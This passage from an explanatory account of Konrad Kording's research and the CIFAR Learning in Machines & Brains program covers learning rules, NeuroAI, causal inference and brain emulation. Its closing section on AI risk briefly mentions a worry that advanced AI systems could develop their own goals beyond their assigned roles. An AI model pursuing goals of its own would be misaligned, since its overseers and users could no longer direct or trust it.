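Ahmad and colleagues soon proposed a simpler way to infer the weights, and compared it with regression discontinuity using code that Richards and Guerguiev had shared. Each neuron keeps two running records of its firing, one fast and one slow. When the downstream neuron spikes, the feedback connection uses the upstream neuron's records to update its estimate of the weight. The estimate goes up if the upstream neuron has just been firing more than usual and down if it has been firing less. This method needs only the spike times, whereas regression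 discontinuity needs four stored numbers per connection for its two lines and a second voltage-like variable in each neuron.

The researchers simulated 100 neurons connected to 10 others and tested how well three methods recovered the weights. With 20% of the input neurons active at a time, regression discontinuity had the highest correlation with the true weights, though the differences were small. It also beat Akrout's method at recovering the signs. When all the inputs were active, Akrout's method improved and regression discontinuity got somewhat worse, so its earlier advantage had depended partly on sparse stimulation. But it did best of the three when the inputs were moderately correlated, the kind of confounding it was meant to handle. This result may be important because real neurons often have correlated activity. The researchers did not test whether the networks could learn a task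 with the recovered weights.

### Is plasticity always about gradients?

In 2023 Richards and Kording made the much broader argument that the study of plasticity, the way connections between neurons change, has always been about gradients. In their view, a physiologist who asks how changes in connections improve behaviour is asking about gradients, even if they don't use the word. The basic reasoning, which the two had set out with Guerguiev in 2019, is that a system can improve through small changes only if those changes correlate with the gradient.

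This follows from the approximation ΔF ≈ ΔWᵀ∇F. But the condition is weak, because a step only has to point partly along the gradient, as (0.05, 0) did in the earlier two-weight example.

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) proves that a wide class of effective learning rules can be written as natural gradient descent, in which a learner multiplies the gradient by a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The matrix can change the step's length and direction, but it always turns the step by less than a right angle. For instance, multiplying the gradient (3, 4) by a matrix with rows (0.03, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.0075) gives the step (0.05, 0). The result supports Richards and Kording's claim that gradients unify the subject, but it also means that calling a rule gradient-based excludes very little.

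The objective is just as hard to identify. Bredenberg and Savin point out that a change which improves one objective also improves infinitely many similar ones, so the choice among them reflects the theorist's preferences. They also mention Hopfield networks, which store memories by strengthening connections between units that are active together. The usual explanation of why this works relies on the stable patterns of activity it creates, not on learning that directly reduces an objective.

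The gradient view is still useful, because it lets researchers compare rules by how closely and how cheaply they approximate the gradient.

Scott and Frank (2024) raise a different difficulty in *Beyond gradients*: following the gradient of the current task can destroy what a network learned earlier. They trained simple networks on 80 tasks in sequence. By the end, the networks trained with gradient descent had completely unlearned the first task. Their own rule detected when the inputs changed and then restricted learning to directions that earlier tasks had not used. Networks trained with this rule forgot very little. In another of their simulations, the changes in the neurons' responses were about 72° away from the gradient. A step at that angle improves performance on the current task only about 31% as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

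This is good evidence against the idea that a brain should always follow the current gradient as closely as possible. It does not contradict the weaker condition, since the steps still improve performance on the current task and the rule modifies parts of the gradient. Scott and Frank mostly used networks with a single linear layer, and they left open how a brain would know when to apply each restriction.

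### The question in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on weight transport. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) extends Akrout's approach, estimating the forward weights from how random fluctuations in one layer vary together with the input to the next layer. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) describes two other methods that use noise to align the weights, one of them for spiking neurons. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) uses error diffusion, which needs neither mirrored nor random feedback and respects Dale's principle by giving positive and negative signals to separate groups of neurons.

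The biological evidence has also grown. In 2023, Bredenberg and Savin found that experiments had confirmed very few theories of this kind, and only in specific cases such as song learning in birds. In a 2025 conference poster, *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, including Lillicrap, used an approximation of gradient ascent to explain changes in the motor cortex during learning with a brain-computer interface.

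In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation and that only one current theory adequately explains how. In this theory, the cortex predicts what will happen and then registers the outcome. The change in each neuron's activity between the two serves as that neuron's error signal. The 2017 dendritic model also relied on a difference between two phases.

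O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues, who stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time. The connection grew stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second halfway through, and weaker when it fell from 50 to 25. It did not change when the rate stayed constant at either level. Under a simple rule that strengthens connections in proportion to joint activity, a constant 50 would produce the most strengthening, so the result is evidence against that rule and for O'Reilly's.

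However, the experiment used tissue outside the body and tested how individual connections respond to a change in activity. It did not test whether the right error reaches each neuron through many layers. Using changes over time as the error signal does not guarantee that it will. Equilibrium propagation, a related method that O'Reilly cites, simply assumes that the forward and feedback weights mirror each other.

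## Kording as co-director: NeuroAI, causality and a changed leadership (2022 to 2026)

Kording became co-director of LMB alongside Bengio on 1 April 2022, the year before he and Richards published their argument about gradients. The program's leadership changed again over the next four years. During that time, Kording wrote about cause and effect, and later argued that neuroscientists should read the brain's wiring directly.

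### A new pair of directors

The co-director oversees the program's "collective intellectual development" (Lerner, 2022, *Konrad Kording Appointed Co-Director the CIFAR Learning in Machines & Brains Program*). In 2022, LMB had more than 30 fellows, advisors and global scholars. The global scholars are early-career researchers on two-year appointments.

LeCun was still co-director in March 2020, according to Davidson's *CIFAR receives grant from Alfred P. Sloan Foundation to support AI research* (2020). Lerner's announcement two years later names only Bengio as Kording's co-director, so Kording probably took LeCun's place. Bengio stepped down later. By December 2025, CIFAR's page *Yoshua Bengio* listed him as chair of the program's advisory committee, although the biography on the same page still called him a co-director.

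Lillicrap was co-director by March 2026. CIFAR's *Timothy Lillicrap* doesn't give a date for his appointment or for when he joined the program. The 2019 framework lists CIFAR as an affiliation for four people but not for Lillicrap, so he may have joined after that. CIFAR renewed LMB in 2025, a natural time for him to replace Bengio, but the change could have come earlier.

CIFAR has not published separate aims for the renewal, but between March and July 2026 it added two "key thrusts" to its description of the program: using neuroscience and cognitive science to understand learning in machines, and using machine learning to understand brains. The two thrusts closely resemble what Hinton's group proposed in 2004. The planned topics include new learning algorithms, memory and credit assignment. Kording and Lillicrap have both worked on credit assignment for much of their careers.

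By July 2026 the program had two directors, 23 fellows of various ranks, five advisors and three global scholars. Hinton was a distinguished fellow and LeCun an advisor. The fellows included Richards and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn.

Richards and another fellow, Joel Zylberberg, led a workshop on neuro-foundation models, which are large models that would learn from a great deal of brain data and then adapt to a new task with relatively little more. For instance, a model trained on recordings from many animals might need only a short recording from a new one. Researchers from universities, companies and non-profits discussed how large such models should be, what they would be for, and who would organize and pay for them. CIFAR does not mention Kording in its account of the workshop.

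### The embodied Turing test

In March 2023 Kording, Bengio, LeCun, Lillicrap and Richards were among 27 authors who called for a large investment in NeuroAI. Their paper, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), argued that AI owed many of its main ideas to neuroscience and that most engineers no longer knew this. For example, studies of the cat's visual cortex inspired the convolutional networks used in image recognition, and studies of animal behaviour inspired reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

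Their main proposal is the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

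The case for starting with animals is evolutionary. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve their senses and movements, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Zador and colleagues infer that building AI with animals' abilities would take considerably more work than getting from there to human intelligence. They would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and primates. For each species, researchers would simulate a realistic body, develop an AI system to control it, and compare its behaviour with recordings of real animals.

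They also hoped to learn from the brain's efficiency. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 1,000 megawatt-hours would power one for about 5,700 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since many people can use a model after a single training run, and the figure for the brain leaves out the energy used during evolution. But the gap is so large that it is reasonable to ask how brains use so little energy. One reason is that neurons use most of their signalling energy when they spike, and a typical cortical neuron may spike less than once a second.

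Zador and colleagues asked for three investments. The first was in training programs for researchers equally skilled in neuroscience and engineering, because few people know which details of the brain an engineer can ignore. The second was in a shared computing platform for developing and testing artificial animals, on the model of a particle accelerator or a large telescope. The third was in more basic research on how neurons compute. They argued that existing US grants, which mostly supported separate groups with separate questions, would not produce anything on the scale of the embodied Turing test.

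The 2023 paper stated that language models struggled with many basic aspects of causal reasoning and physical common sense, and that no AI system was close to passing its proposed test. Since then, language models have become far better at mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning without first learning to move like an animal. This is strong evidence against the order of work that the paper recommends, but much weaker evidence against its claim that neuroscience could help machines move and handle objects, because success in mathematics does not test that claim.

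The test also judges only behaviour, so an artificial beaver could pass with a control system nothing like a beaver's brain, which might satisfy an engineer but not a neuroscientist. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose also requiring a model's internal activity to match the brain's as closely as one individual's brain activity matches another's.

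Zador and colleagues do not explain how their group came together, but their argument predates Kording's directorship. Three of them, Anthony Zador, Doris Tsao and Richards, organized a 2022 conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on using neuroscience to build AI. In January of that year, on Brain Inspired's *BI 125 Doris Tsao, Tony Zador, Blake Richards* (2022), Zador pointed out that John von Neumann drew on the brain when designing the modern computer, and rejected the idea that neuroscience matters to AI only as much as birds matter to aircraft design. Both points reappear in the paper. LMB is one of the paper's 28 affiliations, and its place in the list suggests that it belongs to Richards, though other members may share it. The paper therefore looks more like the product of a wider NeuroAI community than of the program.

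That community has continued to meet. Kording helped plan a NeuroAI workshop in Norway in 2024, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 195 Ken Harris and Andreas Tolias*. In August 2025 Richards led a working group at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, which resulted in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). The manuscript was drafted with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model.

### Money for research on causes

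LMB had made causal inference a priority before Kording became co-director. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave CIFAR a $475,000 grant with Bengio as the investigator (Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, 2019), and CIFAR announced it in March 2020. The foundation wanted machine learning systems to detect causes and not just statistical associations.

The grant was for a conference with economists, statisticians and logicians, and for six smaller research grants of $50,000 each. Davidson says the long-term goal was a kind of causal model that would let a machine perform many tasks in many environments without new data for each.

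Neither Davidson nor the foundation mentions Kording. CIFAR's *Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is ensuring that the benefits of innovation* (February 2023) still described the support as current, so he was co-director for part of the funding period, but there is no sign that he received any of the money. He was already interested in the subject and had, for example, worked with Lansdell on how a neuron could estimate its causal effect.

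He also returned to the MOS 6502, the chip from his microprocessor study. Most methods for finding causes in data rely on a definition of causality that a person wrote into the algorithm. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes a system that learns from examples instead. Researchers can disturb a transistor in the simulated chip to see what it affects. They use these results to train the system to infer causes from recordings of the chip's activity, then test it on cases it has not seen.

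The researchers also tried the method on simulated brain scans and gene networks. Its main limitation is that the training examples must come from the same domain as the test. To use it on a real brain, neuroscientists would first need to establish many causal relations in brains by experiment.

Kording described the chip experiments in *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), a June 2024 CIFAR interview with him, Gopnik and the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar. He said that people learn about causes from explanations, from trying things out and from watching, but that scientists have "absolutely no clue" how the brain does any of this. In his view, robots learn slowly because they lack the expectations about cause and effect that humans are born with, and need huge amounts of data to compensate.

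Gopnik has studied those expectations with a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. Her team first moved the objects for the children, but soon found that the children wanted to test them on the box themselves.

### Causality in the human niche

Kording developed these ideas with Richard Lange of the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) ask why people are so good at causal reasoning and what machine learning could borrow from them. The paper lists "CIFAR LMB" as Kording's second affiliation, after Penn.

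They begin with a reason why more data may not be enough. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but this does not mean that studying lowers grades, because able students may need less time. If researchers do not measure ability, it distorts their estimate:

apparent effect = true effect + (effect of the hidden factor × change in the hidden factor per unit of the cause)

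Suppose an extra hour of study raises a grade by 2 points and an extra unit of ability raises it by 10, but students' ability is on average 0.5 units lower for each extra hour they study. The apparent effect of an hour is then 2 + 10 × (−0.5) = −3 points. Collecting more data of the same kind only makes this wrong answer more precise. Assigning study time at random would break its link with ability and show the true effect of 2 points.

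In machine learning, the usual way to represent such problems is a structural causal model. Each variable in the model depends on its direct causes and some random noise:

xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, εᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the variable, Paᵢ its direct causes, εᵢ the noise and fᵢ the mechanism that connects them. If xᵢ is the wetness of the ground, its causes might be rain and a garden hose. Turning on the hose wets the ground but does not change the rain or how rain wets the ground. A researcher can therefore use the model to predict the result of an action, not just describe what usually occurs together.

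Lange and Kording accept that these models work well in medicine and economics, where experts have already chosen the variables. But a robot with a camera receives only pixels and has to discover the variables itself.

Everyday situations also break some of the usual assumptions. The models normally exclude causal loops, but dominoes in a ring can each knock over either neighbour, and the direction of cause and effect depends on which one a person pushes. Many models treat mechanisms as unrelated, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. But a person who knows how a light switch works will guess what an unfamiliar button on the wall does.

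People can manage with simpler and less exact models because of what Lange and Kording call the human niche, which consists of people's environment, goals and limitations. Most objects are still most of the time, and only a few interact at once. Similar objects have similar effects, so people can predict what would happen if a balloon fell on a porcupine without having seen it. People can also act to find things out, such as by flipping a switch to see whether it controls a light. Lange and Kording want machine learning researchers to build in similar expectations, along with curiosity, and to worry less about whether a method is guaranteed to recover the one true model.

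Lange and Kording do not build such a system or show that it would outperform a larger conventional one. Their argument about data is also weaker for language models than for systems that only observe the world, because the mathematical limit applies to passive observation, and text is full of other people's experiments and explanations. They acknowledge that language models are beginning to use this knowledge. A model can learn from text that smoking causes cancer without working it out from hospital records. The argument is stronger for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, where nobody has written down what each object does.

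### Reading the brain's wiring

Neuroscientists face the same problem of hidden causes when they record from a brain, because their recordings usually miss most of the neurons. Kording came to doubt that such recordings would ever be enough to explain the brains of mammals. According to Chartable's *On reverse engineering of the roundworm C.elegans with Konrad Kording*, he proposed starting with a worm that has only 302 neurons, stimulating them with light and recording the effects. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, lists a 2024 talk by Kording on emulating the worm, and another on emulating brains.

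By mid-2026 he had a more direct plan, which he described on the Juan Benet Podcast. He argued that the most promising way to understand the brain is to read its wiring, down to the molecular detail of each connection, and build "compilers" that turn this information into a simulation. According to *The Power of a Single Neuron*, Video Highlight's automated summary of the conversation, researchers would measure how a large sample of connections behaves and use the results to train a model that predicts a connection's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply the model to every connection in a scanned brain.

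Neuroscientists have mapped the worm's connections, but they still cannot simulate its behaviour from this wiring diagram. The diagram does not show what each connection does, and a compiler is meant to supply that information. Nobody knows how many kinds of molecule the compiler would have to take into account, and if the number is very large, the plan could become impractical.

In 2019, Kording and Lillicrap urged neuroscientists to study anatomy, development and learning rules because the details of a trained brain are too complicated to describe briefly. Kording now wants to collect those details for a simulation, which can work without a brief description because a computer can store what no person could take in. The podcast summary similarly distinguishes science that people can understand from simulations that are useful even if nobody fully understands them. So Kording could have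 changed his mind about what to do next and still believe that a brain is too complicated to describe briefly.

The two approaches also depend on each other. A simulation with fixed connections could reproduce what a brain does at one moment, but to learn anything new it would need the learning rules that Kording and Lillicrap recommended studying. A detailed wiring map could help test theories of credit assignment, because some of them require feedback connections that the map should reveal.

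### His public statements on AI risk

In the June 2024 interview, Sandusky asked Kording how likely researchers were to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks, within a decade. On a scale from one (impossible) to 10 (certain), he answered "two". Gopnik answered zero, because she does not think there is any such thing. Kording also doubted whether AGI was a desirable goal. He argued that evolution has prepared humans for droughts and other crises too rare for AI systems to learn from, and called current systems good "sidekicks" but not good heroes. He expected AI to make the tedious parts of life obsolete, not people.

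He was still fairly relaxed in 2026. According to the notes for the Juan Benet episode, he "isn't very worried" about AI replacing people. The conversation also covered the idea that companies will favour AI systems that stay within their assigned roles, and the worry that advanced systems could develop their own goals, but the summary does not show who held which view. No clear public statement from Kording on AI regulation or catastrophic risk has been found.

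The program's members disagree about the dangers of AI, so Kording's place in it does not indicate his own opinion. Bengio considers advanced AI a grave danger and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer systems, while LeCun dismisses such fears. Richards thinks fears about AI are overdone, according to SuperDataScience's *Universal Principles of Intelligence*. CIFAR runs a separate research program on AI safety, with support from the Canadian government.
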